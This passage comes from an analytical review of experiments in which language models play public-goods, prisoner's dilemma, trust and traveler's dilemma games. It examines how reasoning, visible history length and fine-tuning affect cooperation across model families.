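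The record that players received included their own past reasons, which may have reinforced whatever they argued first. A player who had once concluded that free-riding was optimal read that conclusion again in each of the next five rounds. The same would have happened to a player who had praised cooperation, which may help explain why Llama and o1-mini moved so far apart after similar starts.

### Changing the rules and the wording

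In an appendix, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the game with different rules for Llama and o1-mini, the most and least cooperative models. Llama's contributions barely changed. It gave between 92 and 95 per cent of its tokens when they changed the multiplier to 1.2 or 2.5, made punishment weaker or more expensive, or halved the endowment, and 86 per cent when they doubled the endowment. Its contributions stayed high even when punishment was weaker, which is further evidence that sanctions weren't what sustained cooperation in its groups.

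o1-mini remained the far less cooperative of the two throughout, but its results moved around more:

| Change to the rules | o1-mini's average contribution | Share of endowment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 of 20 | 27% |
| Multiplier 1.2 | 4.0 of 20 | 20% |
| Multiplier 2.5 | 1.4 of 20 | 7% |
| Punishment removes 1 token instead of 3 | 6.1 of 20 | 31% |
| Punishment costs 3 tokens instead of 1 | 3.3 of 20 | 17% |
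| Endowment of 10 | 5.0 of 10 | 50% |
| Endowment of 40 | 6.1 of 40 | 15% |

Some of these changes in behavior are hard to explain as calculation. Raising the multiplier to 2.5 means the giver loses less by contributing and the group gains more, yet o1-mini contributed less than under any other rules. Each altered version ran only once, so the differences may be due to chance. The checks support the broad contrast between Llama and o1-mini but little else.

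The researchers also rewrote the game as a community project, in which "community members" made "investments" and chose between an "Accountable" and an "Independent" group. The new prompt changed more than the vocabulary, because it asked players to consider what might be best for the community's success. Llama's average stayed at 18.8 tokens. o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent, although it chose the sanctioning group no more often than before. That is a large drop, but a second run might not reproduce it.

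The rewritten prompt asked Llama to state its contribution before giving its reasons, and Llama contributed the same amount as before. Its generosity doesn't seem to depend on a few sentences of argument in either direction.

### Delayed returns and newer models

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a similar contrast in a game where players must contribute to a project through a construction phase before it yields any return. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B drifted into free-riding and never finished the project, while groups of Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. Messages in which players committed to specific numbers that others could check helped much more than vague slogans. Mixed groups were also more likely to escape the deadlock.

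The comparison can't support the paper's claim that Qwen failed because of its stronger reasoning. Neither model is reasoning-trained, and the two come from different developers, with different training data and tuning. In an ordinary public-goods game with no delay, Bin Tareaf found a wide gap between close relatives of the same two models. By round ten, Qwen2.5-7B was contributing 48 per cent of its endowment and Llama 3.1 8B 97 per cent. Across all eleven models in that game, final contributions ranged from none of the endowment to all of it, though none of the models used extended reasoning. With so much variation among models that don't reason at length, a difference between any two models is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

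The same objection applies to the comparison between o1-mini and Llama, because the models being compared are still different models. It is weaker here because each side includes more models and several come from OpenAI.

Among newer models, too, cooperation in repeated games did not depend consistently on reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues ran a repeated version of their three-player public-goods game, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Those odds are high enough to make cooperation the better choice if the others retaliate against defection. GPT-5.2, which reasoned before answering, still often defected in the first round, as did GPT-4o and a version of Qwen3-30B without built-in reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash achieved 63 per cent of the possible gain from mutual cooperation, averaged over four repeated games, compared with 65 per cent without reasoning.

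## Is the reasoning responsible, or the way each model was trained?

GPT-4o and o1 differ in training as well as in reasoning, as do the models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared. Switching thinking on and off in a single model better isolates the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado did this in one-shot games and found that reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in Qwen3-30B but barely changed it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Affonso did the same in repeated games with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found almost no change in either.

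### Three pairs of models in repeated games

Affonso averaged each model's cooperation over ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public-goods games. In the other three, players draw on a shared resource, split a restaurant bill or decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters and randomized their order, so a preference for one label or position can't explain the results.

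The six models below played one another, copies of themselves, ten other models and a set of fixed strategies. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each of the six cooperated, first overall and then by what its partner did in the previous round.

| Pair | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off → on | 39.8 → 39.3 | 68.5 → 67.9 | 5.1 → 3.7 |
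| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 28.5 → 26.5 | 54.0 → 50.1 | 11.1 → 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 31.0 → 36.6 | 54.8 → 50.7 | 8.8 → 22.8 |

Each overall figure is based on 283 to 587 games, enough to rule out a large effect. Judging by the published spread of results, thinking changed Haiku's average by between -5 and +4 percentage points, and Gemini's by between -5.5 and +1.5. Both models cooperated often enough without thinking that a collapse would have been visible.

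Thinking made these models better at strategic games without making them noticeably less cooperative. In all three pairs, the thinking version scored higher in games that reward several steps of reasoning, such as one where players try to guess a fraction of the average of everyone's guesses.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 started from the same base model, but R1 then went through its own reasoning training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of training from those of thinking. R1 cooperated 5.6 percentage points more often than V3, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The difference comes from forgiveness, since R1 cooperated after 22.8 per cent of its partners' defections, compared with 8.8 per cent for V3. If R1 had forgiven only as often as V3, its overall cooperation rate would have been about 31 per cent, the same as V3's.

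Two features of the experiment could have hidden an effect of thinking. The averages pool ten games and many partners, so a fall in cooperation in one game could cancel a rise in another. The models with thinking off were also free to write before they chose, unlike Li and Shirado's baseline models, and Affonso collected more than half a million written responses. If the first few steps of analysis cause most of the drop in cooperation, as they seemed to with GPT-4o, then turning thinking on would have little further effect on a model that already writes a short analysis.

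### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Cooperation varied much more between developers and between generations than between thinking on and off. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3.

Both companies were adding reasoning to their models over this period. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash are built to reason, although Affonso lists only Haiku 4.5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 as thinking models. If training a model to reason always made it defect more, Google's models should have become less cooperative too.

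The trends are less consistent among the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7 per cent of rounds, GPT-5.3 in 23.0 and GPT-5.4 in 48.4. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.7. Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI, a fall from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, also compares a Mini model with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class. GPT-4.1 Nano already cooperated in only 15.1 per cent of rounds, so part of that fall comes from size.

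Among Anthropic's models, cooperation varied by size instead. The two versions of Haiku, the smaller model, cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, while the four larger Sonnet and Opus models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. Affonso suggests that this may be due to the company's "constitutional AI" method, in which a model learns to judge its answers against written principles, but acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause.

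Affonso also calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but the published rates give that claim only modest support. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between them, but dividing them at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. The rates for OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent, so it is hard to predict how a model will play just from knowing that OpenAI made it.

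A model's cooperation rate also varies from game to game. Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, yet it was among the least cooperative of the 25 models in these repeated games. It defected far more in the repeated games even though partners there could reward cooperation. Differences in the prompts' wording and in how much analysis they allowed may have affected its choices more than the incentives did.

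### A range that mixes two experiments

The study's best-known result, the range from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, compares models that faced different partners. Sixteen models, most of them small, played one another and the fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. The nine frontier models, including Opus, played only the fixed strategies, once each. Each frontier model's average is based on 56 to 90 games.

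The difference in partners matters because most of the models respond to what their partners do. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after a partner had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after a partner had defected. Its partners had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku's partners. If Opus's partners had cooperated only as often as Haiku's, and Opus had responded in the same way, it would have cooperated in about 49 per cent of rounds after the first, instead of about 68. That adjustment is probably too large, because some of the fixed strategies cooperate only with a player who cooperates, so Opus's own behaviour produced some of its partners' cooperation.

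GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1 per cent of the rounds that came just after its partner had cooperated, so more cooperative partners would hardly have changed its score at the bottom of the range. Among the sixteen models that played under the same design, cooperation still ranged from 1.5 to 56.8 per cent. All three pairs in the table above are among those sixteen, so the mixture of designs doesn't affect the comparison of thinking on and off.

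### Old and new models against scripted partners

De Melo and colleagues compared older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all with thinking set high). Each game was a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one. If both players chose green, they got 5 points each, and if both chose blue, they got 3 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose blue got 7 and the other got 2.

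The partner followed one of two scripts. Under the generous script, the partner always rewarded cooperation and often overlooked a defection. Under the extortionate script, the partner cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating, while ensuring that the model never came out ahead. The researchers also varied the partner's stated reputation and the expression on its animated face.

The reasoning models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. The paper reports 74.4 and 33.4 per cent for the older models, but the 33.4 is almost certainly a misprint. It is identical, including the margin of error, to the figure for partners with a bad reputation, and it doesn't fit the paper's other averages. If it were correct, the older models would have cooperated in 53.9 per cent of rounds overall. They averaged 58.5 per cent with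 partners who had a good reputation and 33.4 with those who had a bad one, so they would have to average about 70 per cent with partners whose reputation was unknown. But the paper reports that cooperation was highest with a good reputation. Together, the averages for reputation and emotion imply a true figure between 20 and 26 per cent.

With that correction, the older group cooperated about 48 to 54 points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and the newer group cooperated 73.5 points more. But the older group's averages include people from an earlier experiment, who responded to the partner's script less than any of the models did. Leaving the people out would widen the older group's gap and bring it closer to the newer group's.

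Separating the results by developer also weakens the contrast. De Melo and colleagues report how much of each model's behaviour the partner's script explained, on a scale from 0 to 1 that leaves out the effects of other factors. The figure changed little between Claude 3.5 (0.957) and Claude 4.6 (0.954), or between GPT-4o (0.717) and GPT-5.2 (0.685). Only between Google's models did it change much, from 0.318 to 0.863. The apparent effect of reasoning across all three developers may therefore come mostly from the change in Google's models.

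Claude's overall cooperation rate barely changed, from 56.8 per cent of rounds before to 56.7 after, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 42.9 to 54.4 per cent.

### When cooperating is always best

In the harmony game, green earned 8 points if the partner chose green and 7 if the partner chose blue, while blue earned 7 and 3 respectively, so the partner's behaviour shouldn't affect the choice. The older models chose green only about 60 per cent of the time. Their explanations suggest that they were often copying the partner. GPT-4o, for example, wrote that it was safer to defect because both players had defected in the previous round.

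That makes the older models' record in the prisoner's dilemma harder to interpret. A model that copies its partner even when doing so lowers its score may look like a careful reciprocator with a generous partner, but its cooperation in that case isn't good evidence that it is willing to sacrifice.

The newer models chose green every time in the harmony game. To test whether this depended on long deliberation, de Melo and colleagues reran the game with thinking effort at its lowest setting, once for each combination of model and partner traits. The models still chose green, except that Claude switched to blue in round 5 of one game in an attempt to get an uncooperative partner to change course. GPT-5.2 chose correctly but sometimes misdescribed the payoffs, treating green as only weakly better than blue.

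Much of the newer models' understanding therefore seems to come from training, since it remained when they thought less. The researchers draw a cautious version of this conclusion. The test covered only the harmony game, where cooperating requires no sacrifice, so it can't show whether less thinking would have made the same models more generous in the prisoner's dilemma. The lowest setting may also still allow some thinking.

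Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee this understanding either. De Melo and colleagues also tested six open models, including "Thinking" versions of Kimi-VL and Qwen 3.5, and none cooperated throughout the harmony game.

### The last round

When a model knows which round is the last, cooperating in that round can't help it later. Affonso reports that the largest Claude models mostly kept cooperating to the end, the Gemini 3 models cooperated until the last round and then stopped completely, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at any point. Affonso thinks the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models use it to build a reputation they can exploit at the end. But Affonso leaves open the possibility that the Claude models simply don't apply backward induction to these choices.

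These patterns don't correspond to whether a model reasons. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, but its rate fell from 47.1 per cent in round nine to 1.5 per cent in round ten, much like Gemini 3 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate roughly halved, from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent, which fits none of the three descriptions.

De Melo and colleagues report the last-round choices in their games separately for generous partners, which allows a closer comparison. This table gives the percentage who cooperated, combining the results for different facial expressions.

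| Player | Partner's reputation good | Unknown | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 98 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 71 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 67 | 30 |
| People | 57 | 53 | 47 |

OpenAI's models changed completely between the two generations, while Anthropic's didn't change. GPT-5.2 thought at length and defected even against partners it expected to cooperate, as a selfish player should. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also thought at length, but whenever its generous partner cooperated in the last round, it cooperated too, giving up the 2 extra points it would have earned by defecting. According to the paper's text, Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners of good reputation, but the paper's own counts show that it did so 26 times out of 30.

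A different experiment found the same split between OpenAI's newer model and the rest. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B played one another in games of exactly ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, except that GPT-5 always defected in the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also built to reason, but it cooperated in the last round even though defecting would have earned it more points.

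GPT-5 cooperated in nine out of ten rounds in those games, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's games. The two sets of games used different partners and prompts. Still, reasoning models of the same generation from the same developer behaved very differently.

### Rarer cooperation or more selective cooperation?

In Affonso's data, switching thinking on hardly changed how much Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted their cooperation to their partner's behavior. The difference between how often a model cooperated after a partner had cooperated and after a partner had defected rose from 63.4 to 64.2 points for Haiku and from 42.9 to 43.5 for Gemini. Both models forgave defections less often when they thought, but they also rewarded cooperation slightly less often. DeepSeek-R1 was much less selective than V3, with a difference of 27.9 points compared with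 46.0.

The on/off tests therefore don't support the idea that thinking makes a model more responsive to its partner's last move. De Melo and colleagues found that newer models were more selective, but this may be because of how those models were trained, or because the older group's averages included people. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones did so only in separate runs.

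Thinking seems to help models act on more complicated conditions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* includes one of the few tests that vary the length of thinking in a recent model. The researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash a score for how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, then had it play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

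If the score, s, is the chance that the partner makes the same choice as the model, and the partner otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is therefore better when s is above 50 per cent.

At all four effort settings, including one in which it wrote no reasoning, Gemini moved from defection to cooperation as the score rose. The change was gradual with low effort, but with high effort it happened abruptly at 50 per cent, close to the calculated threshold. Thinking longer made Gemini's choices follow the calculation more closely, which increased cooperation at some scores and reduced it at others. The test covered only one model, with ten answers at each score.

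Pal and colleagues found something similar across models when they changed how likely the game was to end after each round. As that chance rose from 1 to 50 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in at least some situations, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't respond to it. When players had to give up more to cooperate, GPT-5 moved towards constant defection, but Claude kept the same strategy until it had to give up as much as its partner gained. Gemini and GPT-5, which adjusted most sensibly to the length of the game, are also the two models that reason by default. The prompt asked for a single letter with no explanation, but they may still have reasoned without showing it. However, these are again different models, so their training could also explain the contrast.

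### Could reasoning training change the default?

The on/off test can't detect any lasting effect of reasoning training, because a model keeps that training when reasoning is off. Tewolde and colleagues suggest such an effect to explain why Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games whether or not it reasoned, and why a version of Qwen3-30B without built-in reasoning also defected. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. A model could then have learned from that text that defection is the best choice, and would give that answer without working it out.

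But their instruction to maximise points could also explain these results. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all began defecting almost every time. GPT-4o came out before reasoning-trained models were publicly released and had to answer with one letter, so it defected without long reasoning or that kind of training.

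Li and Shirado's results also suggest that reasoning training doesn't always remove a model's conciliatory default. Their version of Qwen3-30B had been trained to reason, but when it was given no goal, it still cooperated with thinking off and stopped only with thinking on. The reasoning itself was therefore responsible for the drop in cooperation, at least for that model in that game.

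## Does deliberation help or harm cooperation over hundreds of rounds?

Most of the repeated games described so far last ten to twenty rounds, too few to show whether reasoning helps or hinders recovery from a defection. *The Memory Curse*, by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues, tests this over 500 rounds. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see and whether they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Seeing more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Reasoning made the decline steeper on average, but its effect varied widely, and it raised cooperation in four combinations when models could see the most rounds.

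### Four games with a visible record

Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) played against copies of themselves in four games from Tewolde and colleagues. One was a prisoner's dilemma, and another was the three-player public-goods game in which a giver gets back half of any contribution. The other two work as follows:

- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, but the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Undercutting a partner who claims 5 by claiming 4 therefore earns 6 points, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.
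- In the trust game, both players get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only player 2 defects, player 2 gets 20 and player 1 gets nothing. If only player 1 defects, player 1 gets 6 and player 2 gets 2.

Liu and colleagues told the model that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one and that it should maximise its total long-run payoff. At those odds, cooperation is the better long-run choice if the partner retaliates against defection. The prompt also listed everyone's choices and payoffs from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. In the main experiment, the model reasoned in up to 500 words before choosing. Each combination of settings was run three times.

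The effect of a longer record of past rounds depends on both the model and the game. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92.1 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, but the rate was already down to 36.2 per cent when it could see five, and it was 20.6 per cent when it could see 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent in the trust game as the record grew, yet it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma whether it could see one past round or 80.

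The count of 18 includes small declines as well as large ones. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game, for example, fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation didn't decline for five of the seven models. Across all 28 combinations, average cooperation fell from 77 per cent with two visible rounds to 50 per cent with 80.

Liu and colleagues compare their result with an experiment on people. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same relative payoffs. Cooperation peaked at about 60 per cent when the students could see two past rounds with their current partner, and it was significantly lower with four. But four was the longest record tested, and cooperation still ended above 50 per cent, so the experiment only weakly supports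 the idea that long records ruin cooperation among people.

A third experiment found a steep decline in cooperation over an equally short range. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperation fell from 89.9 per cent with no memory to 7.8 per cent with three remembered encounters per neighbour. These agents had randomly assigned personalities, some anxious or disagreeable. Without personalities, cooperation fell less, from 96.2 to 50.9 per cent, so the effect of memory depended heavily on how ready some agents already were to defect.

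### How one defection can last

Liu and colleagues explain the decline as a cycle:

1. One player defects, perhaps by chance, since the models' answers are partly random.
2. The defection stays in the visible record. It disappears after two rounds if the history length is 2, but remains for 80 rounds if the length is 80.
3. The other player reads the record, reasons that its partner is unreliable, and defects in return.
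4. The retaliation enters the record too, and gives the first player a reason to defect again.
5. Defections come to fill the record, and both players treat defection as the established pattern.

GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection is an extreme version of this, since it needed only one entry in the record.

When GPT-OSS-20B could see two past rounds of the public-goods game, for example, it argued in its written reasoning that contributing would encourage others to contribute later. When it could see 20, it wrote, "Only switch to A0 if both opponents play A0 together", where A0 meant contributing. If all three copies of the model adopt that rule after a defection, none can contribute first, so cooperation can't restart. When the model could see 80 rounds, by round 500 it just restated the previous round's result and defected.

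Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' reasoning. As the history length rose from 2 to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell by 57 per cent. Its use of defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" also fell slightly. The models apparently considered cooperation less, rather than becoming more suspicious. But a model that has been defecting for hundreds of rounds has little cooperation to write about, so the change in language could be a result of the collapse in cooperation as well as a cause.

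Liu and colleagues ran a better test of the explanation by changing the record. In the trust game, with 80 rounds visible, they kept the two most recent rounds and replaced the other 78 with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates with those for a fully real record and for a record of only two rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
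|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

Cooperation was higher with a long record of cooperation than with a short one, so the length of the record can't explain the drop. The effect faded as Liu and colleagues put back more real rounds. With 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, Gemma's cooperation rate had already fallen to 10.6 per cent.

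This also suggests a simple reason why some combinations never declined. If no player defects early on, a record of 80 rounds contains only cooperation and gives everyone a reason to continue. Those models may have kept cooperating just because there were no defections to forgive, rather than because they are more forgiving.

Removing defections from the record without adding cooperation had little effect in a smaller experiment. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, deleted a partner's defections from the record at round 14 of 20. Cooperation then fell by 5.1 percentage points, almost the same as the 5.4 points when they deleted nothing. Cooperation fell further in models that wrote reflections on the game, and Monoli and colleagues suggest that these models kept following their own earlier arguments for defecting.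 However, the partner was a script that always defected, so returning to cooperation would have been a mistake.

Liu and colleagues also paired players with different history lengths. In the trust game, copies of Llama-4-Scout that saw two past rounds cooperated 32.3 per cent of the time, while their partners, who saw 80, cooperated 4.2 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to the longer history, but the player with the longer history was always player 2, who earns more by defecting whatever player 1 does. Player 1 earns more by cooperating if player 2 cooperates, so the gap could come from the roles. The public-goods game has no such roles, and its results varied by model. In groups with one short-memory player and two long-memory players, GPT-OSS-20B's short-memory player contributed 37.7 per cent of the time and the others 5.0 per cent. For Llama-4-Scout, the figures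 were almost equal, at 90.7 and 89.8 per cent.

### Taking the reasoning away

To test whether reasoning contributes to the decline, Liu and colleagues repeated the games with a prompt that kept the rules, the goal and the record but replaced the instruction to think first with one to output only the action. This table shows the average cooperation rate across the seven models, first without reasoning and then with it.

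| Game | No visible rounds | 2 visible rounds | 80 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97.2 → 43.1 | 99.5 → 98.4 | 89.3 → 86.6 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 57.4 → 30.9 | 63.7 → 74.1 | 56.6 → 39.3 |
| Public-goods game | 49.2 → 13.7 | 75.5 → 78.5 | 56.1 → 50.9 |
| Trust game | 2.6 → 4.2 | 62.5 → 57.7 | 39.6 → 23.2 |
| All four games | 51.6 → 23.0 | 75.3 → 77.2 | 60.4 → 50.0 |

Reasoning made almost no difference on average with two visible rounds, but it lowered cooperation by about 10 points with 80. Going from two visible rounds to 80 reduced cooperation by 27 points when the models reasoned and by 15 when they didn't. This supports the claim that reasoning makes the decline worse, but much of the decline happens without written reasoning.

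Individual results vary widely around the average. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 combinations, identical in seven and lower in four. The next table lists the five largest gaps in favour of answering directly, then the four combinations in which cooperation was higher with reasoning.

| Model and game, 80 visible rounds | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
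|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust | 100 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's | 85.2 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, traveler's | 100 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B, public goods | 100 | 50.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 69.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, traveler's | 66.6 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 1.6 | 7.3 |

Across the 23 combinations other than the first five, cooperation was less than one point higher with reasoning. The paper emphasises the "maximum deliberation penalty", which, for each model, counts only the game in which reasoning hurt it most. That is a fair way to show how large the harm can be, but it leaves out every case in which reasoning helped.

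Gemma's public-goods games are the clearest of those cases. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed nothing at almost every history length, including the shortest. With reasoning, it contributed in 53 to 75 per cent of rounds whenever it could see at least two past rounds. Reasoning may help by giving a model that would otherwise keep repeating its defections a chance to try something else. In the trust game, for example, Gemma reasoned after a defection that its partner would expect another one, and it switched to cooperation to break the pattern. With 80 visible rounds of the same game, though, Gemma used its reasoning to justify copying its partner's defections.

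Cooperation still collapsed when the GPT-OSS models were told to output only their action. As the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 96.8 to 25.3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 90.6 to 1.6 per cent in the trust game. But OpenAI trained both models to reason before they answer, so they may have reasoned despite the instruction. If they did, the experiment understates the effect of reasoning in these two models.

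Some results without reasoning also varied widely between runs. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game averaged 1.5 per cent with 10 visible rounds, 72.8 with 40 and 44.9 with 80, and the standard deviation was almost 40 points at both 40 and 80 rounds. With only three runs, an average like that depends on whether one of them happened to start cooperatively. Reasoning didn't always make play more predictable. With reasoning and 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 per cent in the traveler's dilemma, which is what one fully cooperative run and two near zero would produce.

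The results without reasoning at three visible rounds look like an error. Gemma contributed in 79.2 per cent of public-goods rounds at that length and in none at any other. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate in the trust game was 100 per cent with two visible rounds, 60.9 with three and 100 with five. Both figures at three rounds are close to the results with reasoning at the same length (71.0 and 50.8), so some of the runs without reasoning may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake. The comparisons at 0, 2 and 80 rounds don't use these results.

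In the traveler's dilemma, the cooperation rate can also exaggerate the harm. With reasoning, Qwen's rate fell by 77 percentage points, but its average payoff fell by only 18 per cent (from 4.85 to 3.97 points a round). Two players who both claim 4 earn 4 points each, so Qwen had probably settled just below full cooperation. In the trust game, by contrast, Llama-3.3-70B's payoff fell from 10 to 4.66 points, close to the 4 points for mutual defection.

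### When there is no record to reason about

Reasoning had its largest average effect when the models could see no past rounds. Llama-3.3-70B contributed in every public-goods round without reasoning and in 2.9 per cent of rounds with it. Gemma's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 99.9 to 2.7 per cent. The trust game was the only one in which reasoning made little difference, because nearly all the models defected with or without it.

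The models had no record of earlier defections, so accumulated defections can't explain these results. With no visible history, each round is in effect a separate one-shot game, and the drop resembles the one Li and Shirado found. The drop may also be partly sensible, because players who can't see the past can't punish a defection, so each earns more by defecting.

Gemma's prisoner's dilemmas suggest that its reasoning took this into account. With reasoning and at least one visible past round, Gemma's players earned exactly 200 points a round, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so they must have cooperated from the first round. No history exists in round one, so the main difference at that point was how many past rounds the prompt said Gemma could see. Gemma cooperated when told it could see past rounds and defected when told it couldn't. Without reasoning, it cooperated in both cases.

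The prompt makes this harder to interpret. Even with no visible history, it stated that the other player would see the models' choices in later rounds, which gave any model that believed it a reason to cooperate. Poor reasoning also contributed. In one trust game with no history, Gemma compared only the current round's payoffs and wrote that cooperating "guarantees" 10 points, which is false if the partner defects. It then defected, even though a guaranteed 10 points would have been the safer option.

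### Training a model to look ahead

If reasoning harms cooperation because it dwells on past defections, reasoning about the future might do the opposite. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They built the set from reasoning that six models had written during public-goods games:

1. They kept only texts containing forward-looking terms such as "long-term" or "mutual benefit".
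2. Llama-3.3-70B scored 12,000 of these for how much they looked ahead, how coherent they were and how specifically they discussed the game's history.
3. The researchers kept the highest-scoring texts and removed near-duplicates, which left 1,751 for training and 92 for checking the result.

The fine-tuned model cooperated far more in all four games. These are the rates with 80 visible rounds:

| Game | Before | After | Change in points |
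|---|---|---|---|
| Public-goods game | 50.3 | 99.9 | +49.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100 | +14.7 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100 | +65.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 | +79.3 |

The model trained only on examples from the public-goods game, but its improvement carried over to three other games. Its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming changed by less than three points.

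The main weakness is that 98 per cent of the selected texts ended in a decision to cooperate. Liu and colleagues didn't select for that decision, but the model trained on these texts may have learned to cooperate, to reason about the future, or both. Training a second copy on cooperative decisions with a different style of reasoning would help distinguish these possibilities.

Of the other games to which Mistral's cooperation transferred, only the traveler's dilemma provides good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model learned to pick a particular label. According to the paper's appendix, A0 was the cooperative action in the public-goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, so a habit of choosing A0 would look like cooperation in all three. In the traveler's dilemma, A0 was the lowest claim and A3 the cooperative one, and the fine-tuned model still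 mostly chose A3. That game was also the least stable, with between 12 and 25 per cent of runs collapsing into defection at history lengths of 5, 20 and 40.

The fine-tuned model also played only against copies of itself. Two players who always cooperate would score 100 per cent, as would two who cooperate because they expect retaliation, but a selfish partner could exploit the first kind. Changing partners may also make cooperation harder, since Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition sustained far less cooperation among models when the other players changed from round to round.

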